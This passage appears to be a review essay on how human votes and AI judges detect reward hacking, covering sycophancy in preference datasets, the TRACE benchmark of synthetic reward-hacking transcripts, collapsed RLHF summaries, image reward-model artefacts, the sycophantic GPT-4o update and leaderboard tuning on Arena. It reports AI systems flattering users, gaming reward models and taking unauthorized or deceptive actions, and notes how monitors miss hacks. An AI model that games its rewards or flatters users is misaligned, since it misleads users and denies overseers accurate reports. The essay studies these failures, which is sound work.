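In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) distinguished warranted from unwarranted agreement with users. They used an AI model to grade responses from "strong challenge" to "explicit validation", and to label whether the user's claim was valid. In a check on 299 examples, the model's labels for inappropriate agreement matched the majority of human labels 92% of the time. They applied the model to three datasets of human choices: Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which Sharma and colleagues had sampled; Chatbot Arena (now Arena); and Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries.

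The table shows how much more often the winning response was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claim | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

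The overall preference for agreement is modest. In most pairs from Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, the two responses were equally agreeable. Where they differed, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite Cheng and colleagues, who found small but significant differences in the same direction in four datasets.

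Much of this preference is harmless, because a model should agree with a valid claim. The 23-point margin for invalid claims on Chatbot Arena is more worrying, but it could be quite imprecise. The table includes any category with more than 100 comparisons, and a margin based on only about 100 would be uncertain by about 13 points either way.

If the difference is real, the voter's role may explain part of it. Chatbot Arena voters judge responses to their own messages, so the person who made the mistake also judges the correction. The crowd workers behind HH-RLHF only imagined that they had written the message. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that annotators for Community Alignment may have paid more attention to values. This explanation is a guess, because the three datasets also differ in topics and in the models that wrote the responses.

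Someone who votes for an agreeable but wrong response may not know it is wrong, or may know and still prefer the kinder answer. Fact-checking tools would help in the first case but probably not in the second.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if most claims in a dataset are valid, raters may have good reasons to reward agreement with them, but the reward model may learn to value agreement in general. Hahm and colleagues demonstrated the same kind of mistake with answers that mentioned "AI". Developers could reduce the risk by including more claims that need correcting in the dataset.

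### Engineers and AI judges reading agents' transcripts

Most of the faults in these experiments were ordinary errors or flattery. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) describes TRACE, a benchmark that deals with reward hacking. It contains 517 transcripts of a coding agent working with a user, averaging 26 messages each. Of these, 268 include reward hacking and 249 don't. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote all of them as realistic fiction, so they aren't records of real training.

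Three software engineers, each with at least two years in the industry, reviewed the transcripts independently. They scored realism from 1 to 3, based on whether a real agent could behave that way, the events were believable, the conversation flowed naturally, and the hack was suitably subtle. The average score was 2.96, and the engineers accepted about 81% of the transcripts they reviewed. The average is high partly because Deshpande and colleagues removed transcripts that the engineers rejected or strongly disagreed about.

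The engineers also scored how hard it was to tell whether a transcript contained a hack, from 1 (obvious in under five minutes) through 2 (a few minutes of review) and 3 (about a quarter of an hour) to 5 (over an hour or outside expertise needed). The average was 2.5, which suggests that people who are looking for reward hacking and have the full transcript need between a few minutes and a quarter of an hour, far more than the minute or so that a voter might spend.

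The engineers' chance-corrected agreement was 0.78 on whether a transcript contained a hack and 0.82 on the type of hack. That is high, but the transcripts may be easier to judge than real ones. Claude was instructed to produce hacks that careful analysis could detect, and an automatic check on detectability helped filter the transcripts before the engineers saw them. The engineers' labels were also treated as the correct answers, so a hack that all three missed would count as honest work. TRACE is therefore a poor measure of how often people miss reward hacking, though it is useful for testing AI judges.

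Deshpande and colleagues asked AI judges to flag any reward hacking in transcripts shown either one at a time or in groups of five or ten. GPT-5.2, the best of the six models tested, scored 45% on single transcripts and 63% in groups. These scores are macro F1, which accounts for both misses and false alarms, although the paper sometimes describes them as simple detection rates. Random guessing would score about 50% when half the transcripts contain hacks, so 45% is very poor. With the same mix, a judge that caught only 12% of the hacks and raised no false alarms would also score 45%.

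Every model did better when it could compare transcripts, and most of the gain came from going from one transcript to five. Claude Opus 4.5 improved the most, by 34 percentage points. On single transcripts it never wrongly flagged an honest agent, but it missed most of the hacks. It could therefore have improved just by flagging more readily, without getting better at telling hacks from honest work. Separate figures for misses and false alarms would show which happened.

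The judges also identified types of hack more accurately as the share of honest transcripts in the group rose, up to 90%. In the visual-search experiments, by contrast, people missed more targets when targets were rare. An AI judge that sees the whole group at once can use the honest transcripts as examples of normal work, whereas the people saw one display at a time.

These results support comparing transcripts to find faults, which is different from asking which transcript is better. The judges knew what to look for and could flag several transcripts or none. The transcripts in each group also came from different tasks, so the judges weren't comparing attempts at the same task.

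Deshpande and colleagues didn't test whether people, too, would benefit from reading transcripts in groups. At five to fifteen minutes per transcript, an engineer would need 50 minutes to two and a half hours to read a group of ten, longer than the half-hour limit for a session of judging television pictures.

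## Human votes as optimisation proceeds

A developer can also ask people the same question at several points in a training run, since an exploit usually grows as training continues. If the proxy reward keeps rising while human approval levels off or falls, the proxy no longer tracks that approval.

### Summaries that improved and then collapsed

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, ran an early test of this kind at OpenAI. They used RLHF to train language models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, with a penalty that limited how far each model could change. The reward for each summary was

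reward model's score − β × log(p_new / p_old)

where p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the trained model and the original model give to that summary. A large β keeps the trained model close to the original, and a small β lets it go almost wherever the score is highest. The average of the logarithm, called the KL divergence, measures how far the model has moved.

Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models with different values of β, and raters compared each model's summaries with ones written by the people who wrote the posts. With light optimization, raters liked the summaries more. With heavier optimization, their preference fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually they liked summaries less as the reward model's scores rose. At a KL divergence of 250, one summary described a man who wanted to take up gymnastics as a "28yo dude" who "stubbornly postponees"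 it. The researchers note that such summaries still gave the rough gist of the post. Their final models, which people liked, had KL divergences of only 14 and 18.

These raters were much better prepared than most. Stiennon and colleagues took more care preparing them because raters in an earlier project had liked summaries that its researchers thought fairly poor. Recruits were paid to practise on shared examples, and for some pairs they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept only those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. Raters wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before they read the post and compared the two, which exposed ambiguities that reading the post first would have hidden.

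On one set of comparisons, raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The researchers had defined a good summary by their own judgment, so this training brought human approval about as close to the intended goal as the goal's vagueness allowed. After discussing a comparison, the researchers agreed with one another about 95% of the time.

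A study that collects votes over months also has to check that the raters haven't changed. Most batches therefore included comparisons between summaries from the original model and human-written ones. The share of votes for each stayed roughly constant.

Raters agreed with one another 71% of the time when both summaries came from the larger original model, but 60% of the time when both came from its optimised successor. The 60% figure has a standard error of six points, so the drop could be chance. But the reward model's agreement with raters also fell, from 70% to 62%, and those figures are more precise. Perhaps the optimised summaries were closer in quality and so harder to choose between. Whatever the reason, votes become noisier at the stage where a developer is looking for small problems.

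### Traces of the collapse before it happened

Some of the collapse seems to have come from biases in the reward model that were already measurable. Stiennon and colleagues added "What should I do?" to the end of summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories. The smaller of their two final reward models scored the altered summary higher 66% of the time, although the forum isn't for asking advice. Most of the training posts came from relationship forums, where the question would often fit. Almost all the collapsed summaries end with a plea for help. A slightly earlier reward model produced the collapse, so the connection is plausible but unproven.

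Length is another example. When an editor had improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the new version 76% of the time. The larger reward model favoured it 63% or 66% of the time, depending on which of the paper's two counts one uses. The collapsed summaries were long, but the good ones were long too, though less so. People preferred the larger final model's summaries to human-written ones about 70% of the time, and adjusting for length reduced this to about 65%. We can't tell from the votes whether the extra length was useful detail or the beginning of an exploit.

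Even trained raters sometimes accept a small inaccuracy. In a comparison that the researchers published as a hard case, a bride-to-be feared that trying on dresses would make her cry about her absent mother. One summary wrongly said that she had doubts about trying on dresses. The other was accurate but left out most of the post. Four raters chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one.

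Curves like this one take a lot of human labour, and other researchers have often used a model in place of the raters. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold" reward model as the judge, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4. Their curves are therefore not direct evidence of what people would notice.

### Why a preference model overlooks artefacts

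The collapsed summaries were bad throughout, but a picture can be attractive overall and have one badly drawn hand. Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of pictures, each pair made from the same prompt. People had labelled one picture in each pair as free of artefacts and the other as containing them. Hong and colleagues checked which picture various automatic scorers rated higher. Accuracy in the table counts a tie as half right.

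| Scorer | Clean picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS, trained on human preferences | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ImageReward, trained on human preferences | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward, a general quality scorer | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ArtifactReward, built to find artefacts | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

With 202 pairs, the 53% has a margin of error of about seven points, so HPS may have done no better than chance. ArtifactReward is a general vision-language model that is asked whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts, and its score is the probability it gives to "no". Hong and colleagues used software to reword the question repeatedly to reduce mistakes on about 200 labelled images. If those images overlap with the 202 pairs, the 80% is optimistic.

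HPS was trained on human choices, so its failure to favour pictures without artefacts may come from those choices. The voters may not have noticed the artefacts, or they may have noticed them and still picked the more attractive picture, which would be reasonable if they were asked which picture they preferred. It is also possible that the votes did favour clean pictures and HPS failed to learn this. HPS is a modified version of CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, and a network can do that well without detecting a duplicated limb.

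ImageReward's 68% is evidence against blaming votes alone, because it was also trained on human preferences and did clearly better than chance. Ba and colleagues report that, on two collections of human preferences, HPS predicted people's choices 73% of the time, compared with about 88% for two newer models. HPS therefore misses a fair amount of what voters respond to. But it predicts votes much better than it detects artefacts, which suggests that artefacts had only a small influence on the votes it was trained on. This comparison is loose because the pictures were different.

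ArtifactReward did better without training on any preference votes, which suggests that the question voters are asked is part of the problem. Asking directly about artefacts rules out choosing a picture for its colours.

Showing the same 202 pairs to ordinary voters would settle much of this. If they chose the clean picture about 80% of the time, HPS must have learned poorly from votes like theirs. If they chose it about half the time, a second group could be asked which picture contained an artefact. If that group could tell, it would mean that people see artefacts but vote on other grounds. Otherwise, it would mean that they don't see them. With ten people per pair in each group, the two tests would take 4,040 judgments, or less than 70 hours at a minute each.

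Voters may well be torn between how a picture looks and whether it is correct. When Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to training with HPS, the pictures' realism score rose from 0.45 to 0.58 and their aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55. These scores came from GPT-4o. The researchers tracked the training runs with automatic measures and their own inspection, so the study has no curve of human votes to compare with Stiennon and colleagues' curve.

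### Five million votes and a falling score

Ban and colleagues had far more votes, about 5 million after they removed careless voters. The votes came from 14 months of comparisons on Arena between more than 100 image generators. A reward model trained on 10,000 votes led to a generator that beat its original version 54% of the time. That figure rose to 61% with 100,000 votes and 64% with the full set.

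The 64% came from a combination of rewards, including checks on whether the picture followed the prompt. When Ban and colleagues trained the generator FLUX.2-dev on the preference reward alone, the reward kept rising, but quality soon levelled off and then fell.

This seems similar to the summarization result, but here the judge of quality was an AI model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. For 1,000 prompts, it compared pictures from five points in training with the original generator's pictures, and saw each pair in both orders. The trained generator's best win rate was 51%. Its pictures looked at least as good as the original's throughout training, but they followed the prompt less and less well. When PickScore, a public reward model, replaced the Arena reward model, the best win rate was 46%.

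A second AI judge, GPT-5.4, ranked the two runs in the opposite order, with win rates of 42% for the generator trained on the Arena reward and 52% for the one trained on PickScore. The size of the decline on FLUX.2-dev therefore depends on the judge. Ban and colleagues also trained another generator, Ideogram 4, on the Arena reward combined with a reward for rendering requested text correctly. Its win rates were 27% and 29% under the two judges, both indicating serious damage from the training.

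Ban and colleagues put three of their trained generators to a vote on Arena, but none came from these runs, so it is unclear whether people would have rejected the later pictures. The reward model, which was trained on Arena votes, predicted that voters would like these pictures more and more. It may have been wrong because the pictures had become unlike any in its training data, in which case new votes would have exposed the problem. But voters may really prefer a beautiful picture that leaves out a requested object, and then new votes would have confirmed the prediction.

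### What a 60% win leaves open

Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of the generator produced by their combined training and found two recurring exploits, the garbled lettering and the drift towards photographic realism described earlier. They built a detector for each. The lettering detector uses only the new picture. For the realism detector, an AI judge compares the new picture with one that the frozen original model made from the same prompt, and picks the more photographic one. The realism detector is used only when the prompt calls for a non-photographic style.

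When a detector finds the fault it looks for in a picture, it cancels any positive preference reward for that picture. Pictures that pass get no extra reward. Ban and colleagues also tested a bonus for passing, which would give the generator another score to optimise. That version had a win rate of 53%, compared with 63% for the version that only cancels rewards.

Arena's users voted on the original FLUX.2-dev and two trained versions. A difference in Arena scores converts into a win rate by the formula

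win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

so the final version's lead of 69 points corresponds to about 60%.

| Version of FLUX.2-dev | Arena score | Implied win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1132.8 | 50% |
| Trained without the fault detectors | 1190.3 | 58% |
| Average of that version and one trained with the detectors | 1202.1 | 60% |

Each score is uncertain by 13 or 14 points, which puts the 60% figure between 57% and 62%. The 60% figure is also a prediction from the Bradley-Terry model, since the scores come from contests with the other generators on the site.

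People clearly preferred the trained generator, which is much better evidence of improvement than a rising reward, but weak evidence that the exploits had gone. The version without detectors gained 57 points even though it had the exploits that the audit uncovered. The final version gained 12 points more, which corresponds to a win rate of less than 52% against the version without detectors, and the uncertainty in that difference is about 18 points. The votes therefore can't show whether the detectors made any difference to users. As with the writing assistant that invented citations, the same overall win rate could come from a generator with no exploits, or from one where 10% of pictures have garbled lettering and win 33% of the time, while the rest are clean and win 63%.

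The audit was more informative than the win rate because it showed what had gone wrong in particular pictures. But an audit that covers only failures will miss most examples of an exploit that voters or AI judges like, because those will mostly be among the wins.

### Predicting results from votes or from checkable answers

A developer choosing a reward model can test it on human votes or on questions with known answers. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) examined which test better predicts the results of training. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, measures how often a reward model agrees with 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, and how often it picks a correct answer over an incorrect one in mathematics, science, programming, general knowledge and following instructions.

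One study used each of nine reward models to train a separate copy of the language model Llama 3.1 8B. For each of 8,000 prompts, the language model wrote 16 answers and the reward model scored them. The highest-scoring answer and a randomly selected lower-ranked one became a training pair. Arena's users then cast 12,190 votes on the nine resulting models and some models without this training.

Agreement with votes was the best predictor of the results. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for their evaluation. Calculated from their published scores, the correlation between average accuracy on the checkable questions and the final results is about 0.6. Both figures are very imprecise because there were only nine reward models. The 95% range is roughly 0.2 to 0.95 for the first and includes zero for the second, so the two tests could easily rank differently in a larger study.

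The result that the tests had to predict was also a human vote, so it is unsurprising that agreement with Arena's voters in one sample should predict what they choose in another, even where they overlook faults. InternLM2-7B-Reward, for example, picked the working program over a faulty one 44% of the time, worse than guessing, yet the language model trained with it came third of the nine. That ranking would be a poor reason to trust the model's code, though it may fairly reflect how useful the model is to Arena's users, who ask about many things besides programming.

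Frick and colleagues also adjusted the final scores for answer style. Agreement with votes then predicted the results slightly less well, while accuracy on the checkable questions predicted them as well as before, so some of the advantage of votes seems to come from voters' taste in style. Developers who want to know what people will choose should test a reward model on votes, adding the checkable questions if they are worried about hacking.

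The researchers detected over-optimization without human raters by using questions whose answers could be checked. Each reward model chose the best of K answers, with K rising from 1 to 32. On the programming questions, many reward models' choices became more accurate at first as K grew, but then became less accurate, because a larger set is more likely to include a wrong answer that the reward model overrates.

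Picking the best of 32 is a mild form of optimization. Its KL divergence is log 32 − 31/32, or 2.5, by a formula that Stiennon and colleagues give. That is a hundredth of the figure for their collapsed summaries. The ratio exaggerates the contrast, because reinforcement learning tends to reach a higher KL divergence for the same gain in reward and the tasks were very different. Still, automatic tests can reveal a decline well before the output turns into gibberish.

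### Whether votes reveal the early stages

Early hacking can be hard to see because, as Ba and colleagues found, the pictures it produces differ only slightly from normal ones. They wanted to catch it at this stage because a training run is difficult to rescue later. They collected mildly damaged pictures for each reward model and had an AI model summarize what was wrong with them. An AI agent then used these summaries to inspect the training run at intervals. When it found a problem, it removed the reward model responsible and returned to an earlier version of the generator.

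GPT-4o, as this agent, agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test samples, and two other AI models agreed on 84% and 87.5%. So experts and AI models can reach similar verdicts when they are looking for hacking. The figures pool all the samples, so they don't show how well the experts or the models did on the mildest cases. Ten annotators cast ordinary preference votes, but they compared only the finished models, and their votes played no part in the detection.

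Human votes can miss damage that builds up gradually. In one of the runs in *Pref-GRPO*, pictures drifted towards an unnaturally dark style while the reward rose. Suppose each of 20 successive versions is a tenth of a just noticeable difference worse than the one before. People comparing neighbouring versions would choose the earlier one 53% of the time, which looks like indifference, but they would choose the original over the last version 91% of the time. A developer should therefore compare every version with the same fixed reference, as Stiennon and colleagues did.

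Even with a fixed reference, votes start to fall only after hacking has begun. Votes reflect the gains from training minus the losses from its exploits, so they keep rising while the gains grow faster than the losses and peak when the two grow at the same rate. In the invented example below, both are in just noticeable differences.

| Amount of training | Real gain | Cost of exploits | Win rate against the original |
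|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 69% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 75% |
| 15 | 3.0 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 20 | 4.0 | 4.00 | 50% |
| 25 | 5.0 | 6.25 | 20% |

When the win rate peaks, exploits already cancel half of the real gain, and a developer who stops optimising there will release them. The win rate is 69% at one point before the peak and again at one point after it, so a developer can't distinguish the two from a single round of votes, even though the exploits do nine times as much harm at the later point.

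Several rounds of voting can detect a decline, but only once it is large. Showing that the win rate had fallen from 75% to 69% would take about 1,000 votes on each version. At a training amount of 12, just past the peak, the harm from the exploits has grown by 44%, but the win rate has fallen by less than a percentage point, and confirming this would take about 40,000 votes per version. By 25, when the new model wins only one comparison in five, a few dozen votes would be enough. The example also assumes that people dislike the exploits. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, approval was still higher after training, so a developer waiting for approval to fall would have seen nothing wrong.

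Asking people about one trait instead of overall quality could reveal the problem sooner. Ban and colleagues' realism detector uses an AI model to make this kind of pairwise judgment, and people could answer the same question. In the invented example, suppose the exploit is as noticeable as it is harmful. At a training amount of 5, while the overall win rate is still climbing, 57% of people would say the new picture has more of the fault. About 430 votes would be enough to distinguish that from an even split.

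## Human preference signals in deployed systems

Developers also collect human judgments after training, shortly before releasing a model. In April 2025, OpenAI had judgments from users and from its own expert testers on an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The users liked the update, but some of the testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI released the update and withdrew it within days.

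### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an updated model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and changes to how the model used memory. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

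OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account describes an experiment that removed one change at a time, so it's unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline tests, which score a model on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, giving the new model to a small group of users and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. The A/B results, which covered thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, also seemed favourable.

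The expert testers are OpenAI employees who know the company's written rules for model behaviour and spend a lot of time talking to each new model. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh a few testers' vague unease against good test results. It released the model, which it later said was "the wrong call".

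The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, the problem was clear from early usage, user feedback and internal signals. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to give spot checks more weight. It also committed to blocking a release if the model behaves poorly, even when A/B tests look good, and planned an early-testing phase for users who want to give feedback.

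### What one case can show

This is close to a direct contrast between aggregate preference and expert inspection, because both groups judged the same update before the same decision. It also fits the controlled studies of sycophancy, which found that people often reward agreement. But the experts noticed a change in style without identifying the fault, which became clear only after the public release.

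We also don't know how often OpenAI's testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty ones. If they also feel uneasy about 10% of the good ones, 47% of the updates that worry them have a serious fault. If they feel uneasy about 40% of the good ones, that figure falls to 18%, and a company that always listened to them would block many good updates. We can't estimate these rates from the published record, because companies don't publish post-mortems when testers worried and nothing happened.

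Users' thumbs ratings were part of the training reward and also one of the measures in the A/B tests, so the tests could partly repeat the error they were supposed to catch. A side-by-side choice also covers only a single exchange, so it can miss the effect of repeated flattery, which someone may enjoy at first but find grating, or worse, after a few days.

Averages also tend to miss rare harm. OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If the update had dangerously encouraged one in 10,000 of them, it would have affected 50,000 people, but average satisfaction in a small test would hardly have changed.

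### A tuned Llama 4 on LMArena

The same month, Meta released its Llama 4 models and promoted one of them, Maverick, with a high ranking on LMArena, the voting site now called Arena. Voters had judged an "experimental" version tuned for conversation, which differed from the version Meta released.

According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), an experimental version of Llama 4 ranked second on LMArena. LMArena published over 2,000 of that version's contests, which showed that it wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

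In a statement reproduced by Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 model it submitted was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also said it would tighten its policies. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes in Meta's defence that the rules didn't specifically forbid customized versions and that the model's name included the word "Experimental". Meta's head of generative AI denied that the company had trained its models on test questions.

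As far as anyone has shown, the votes accurately recorded what LMArena's visitors liked, but using them to promote a different model was misleading. Whether the tuning was also reward hacking depends on whether it made the answers better or only more appealing, which can't be determined from the rankings. The two versions may have differed in ways besides style, and according to The Decoder, the score differences between models were often marginal.

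### Publishing the best of many tests

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private models that Meta tested on LMArena before the release of Llama 4, or 43 including those on LMArena's leaderboard for models that interpret images. A company could test several variants anonymously and release only the one with the highest score. The paper discloses that some of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

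Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if the models are equally good, because one of them will have been lucky. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

Arena replied that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. This is true, but the researchers were arguing that a company can publish the luckier score. Arena also objected to a simulation in the paper because the researchers had chosen how much the variants' scores would vary. Arena calculated that testing 50 variants adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

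These estimates are easier to compare with a formula. If the variants' measured scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of N beats the average by about

gain = k × σ

where k is 1.54 for ten variants, 1.87 for 20 and 2.25 for 50. The paper gives two figures for its simulation, about 100 points from ten variants in a summary and about 50 points from 20 in the main text. These imply a σ of 65 and 27 respectively. Arena's 11 points imply a σ of 5, close to the 6 points that chance alone would produce with 3,000 votes between evenly matched models.

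The two sides are therefore largely measuring different things. Real variants differ in quality as well as luck, which makes σ larger, and Arena regards finding the better ones as a benefit of testing. New votes remove the part of the gain that came from luck, but not any part that came from an exploit voters like, because the new voters will probably like it too. Picking the most popular of 27 variants optimizes for human approval, even if no variant was trained on votes.

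Singh and colleagues also tested how much a company could gain by training on Arena's data. They trained one model without it and another on a mixture containing 70% Arena data. The first model had a win rate of 23.5% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site, and the second had a win rate of 49.9%. The Arena data had limited benefits on other tasks. Arena points out that an AI model judges ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show that human voters would respond the same way.

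In another post, Willison criticized LMArena's first response on social media for avoiding the issue of cherry-picking. Withholding scores also hides useful information about a company, because readers can't tell whether it succeeded in its only attempt or in just one of 27.

### Removing the effect of style

LMArena already had a partial remedy for models that win with long, heavily formatted answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that then ran the site, introduced "style control". It adds measures of style to the Bradley-Terry model, which otherwise explains each vote only by the strengths of the two competing models. With style control,

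log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature: length, or the number of headers, lists or bold passages. Each γ is the weight that best fits the votes. For length, the difference is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

which LMSYS then rescales. Dividing by the total means that 40 tokens against 20 counts as a big difference (0.33), while 520 against 500 hardly counts (0.02).

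Length had the largest weight, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for headers and bold text. If the rescaling is in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer with a length advantage of one standard deviation would win about 56% of votes between equally strong models, equivalent to a lead of about 43 points on Arena's scale.

The table shows how some models' ranks changed.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
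|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Much of Grok-2-mini's position was apparently due to style, while Claude 3 Opus had been losing votes because of its style. But style control can overcorrect. LMSYS gives the example of a question that needs step-by-step reasoning, where a good explanation makes an answer both longer and better, so penalizing length would also penalize some real quality. The analysis is observational, and LMSYS said it hoped to run randomized trials.

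The method can correct only for features that someone has measured. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists tend to be long and the model attributed part of the effect of length to lists. Similarly, if one chatbot wins votes with invented citations and nobody measures them, most of the benefit will count towards its estimated strength. Adding the number of citations as a fifth feature wouldn't solve this, because it would treat real and invented citations alike.

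The Llama 4 case is consistent with this limit. Style control moved the experimental version from second to fifth, still far above the released version's 32nd place. Some of the remaining gap could come from appealing features that the regression didn't include, or from a real difference in quality.

Later that month, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji counts and an AI model's classification of each response's tone to the regression. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but that figure probably overstates the effect of tone, since cheerful chatbots may also give better answers. In the full regression, each weight for tone was less than a fifth of the weight for length, and the weight for emojis was close to zero. The experimental Llama 4 fell in the rankings again.

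### Later changes at Arena

Arena has since changed its rules and measurements. Under its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a company whose model joins the leaderboard before public release must confirm in writing that the released version will be identical. If the versions differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Companies may still test several variants privately. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 the site has marked the score of a model that voters judged anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. The new votes help correct for scores that were high by luck, but companies can still choose a variant for its appeal to voters.

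In July 2026, Arena began combining human preferences with factual accuracy, which has a default weight of 25%. To measure accuracy, it labelled over 2 million claims from about 170,000 contests. Arena says this makes it essentially impossible for an inaccurate model to come first. Unlike style control, this method could penalize an invented citation without penalizing a real one. But visitors have to turn it on, as Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains. Arena also judges truth by what credible online sources can verify, so the method can't help much with flattery or bad personal advice.

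The same month, Arena's *Product Changelog* announced AutoEvals, which use reward models based on users' votes to rank models. This is cheaper than collecting new votes, but it replaces human approval with a proxy. A chatbot trained on a similar reward model might do well on AutoEvals by exploiting flaws that the two reward models share.

Arena now evaluates agents on their behaviour as well as on votes. In October it introduced an Alignment Index that tracks unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive completion in real sessions. Raters who see only the final output could miss all three.

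Behavioural measures also have flaws. Until September, Arena's "steerability" score measured whether an agent fixed a mistake right after a user corrected it. An agent that made more mistakes had more chances to score, and one that made none earned no credit. Arena now assesses every turn it can judge.

### Users and hired raters

Very negative responses also beat neutral ones on LMArena, 54% of the time. Arena suggests this reflects requests such as "Roast me", where the user wants to be insulted. A hired rater told to reward politeness would have marked these responses down and misjudged what the user wanted.

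Users know why they asked a question, and they decide for themselves what to value in the answer. But they often asked because they didn't know the answer, and they have no obligation to check it. Hired raters follow instructions, and a developer can pay them to look up citations, give them the necessary tools and test them on answers with known faults. But they have to guess what a stranger wanted, and they may ignore any fault that the instructions leave out.

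The GPT-4o case was partly a conflict between these two approaches. Testers judged the model against written rules that discourage sycophancy, while users were free to enjoy it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' comparison of Chatbot Arena's voters with hired annotators, described earlier, provides similar evidence.

Surge AI, which supplies hired raters, compares using LMArena to choosing a doctor by popular vote after two seconds of listening. Surge has a commercial interest in this argument, and the two-second figure is rhetorical, but hurried votes are a real weakness of LMArena.

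Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that may give users more reason to choose carefully. It collects comparisons during ordinary conversations and then encourages the user to switch to the winning model, so a user who votes for a worse answer may get worse answers afterwards. However, users who like flattery will also get more of it by voting for it.

It can be hard to tell a user's error from a legitimate preference. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into side-by-side comparisons of two models partway through. Voters favoured the response on the left, which is clearly a bias. They also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena corrects for both. The second correction makes sense for ranking models in general, but a user halfway through writing a story may have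 good reason to want the next paragraph in the same style.

Developers can learn more by having both users and paid raters judge the same outputs. They could pay raters to check a random sample of the responses that won users' votes for false claims and unwarranted agreement. This could catch exploits that win votes, which an audit of losing responses would miss.

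## How reward-hacking studies collect human judgments today

Some recent papers on reward hacking rely on the judgments of one or two people, sometimes the papers' own authors. Image generation research had a similar problem a few years ago. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani et al., 2023) surveyed 37 papers and found that many used only automatic measures or described their human evaluations too poorly for anyone to repeat them.

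The five papers examined here are all from 2026 and cover pictures, prose, code and data analysis. They were hand-picked, so they can't show how common any practice is. All five describe in some detail how they labelled their data, which also makes them easier to criticize than papers that don't.

### One author and 30 prompts

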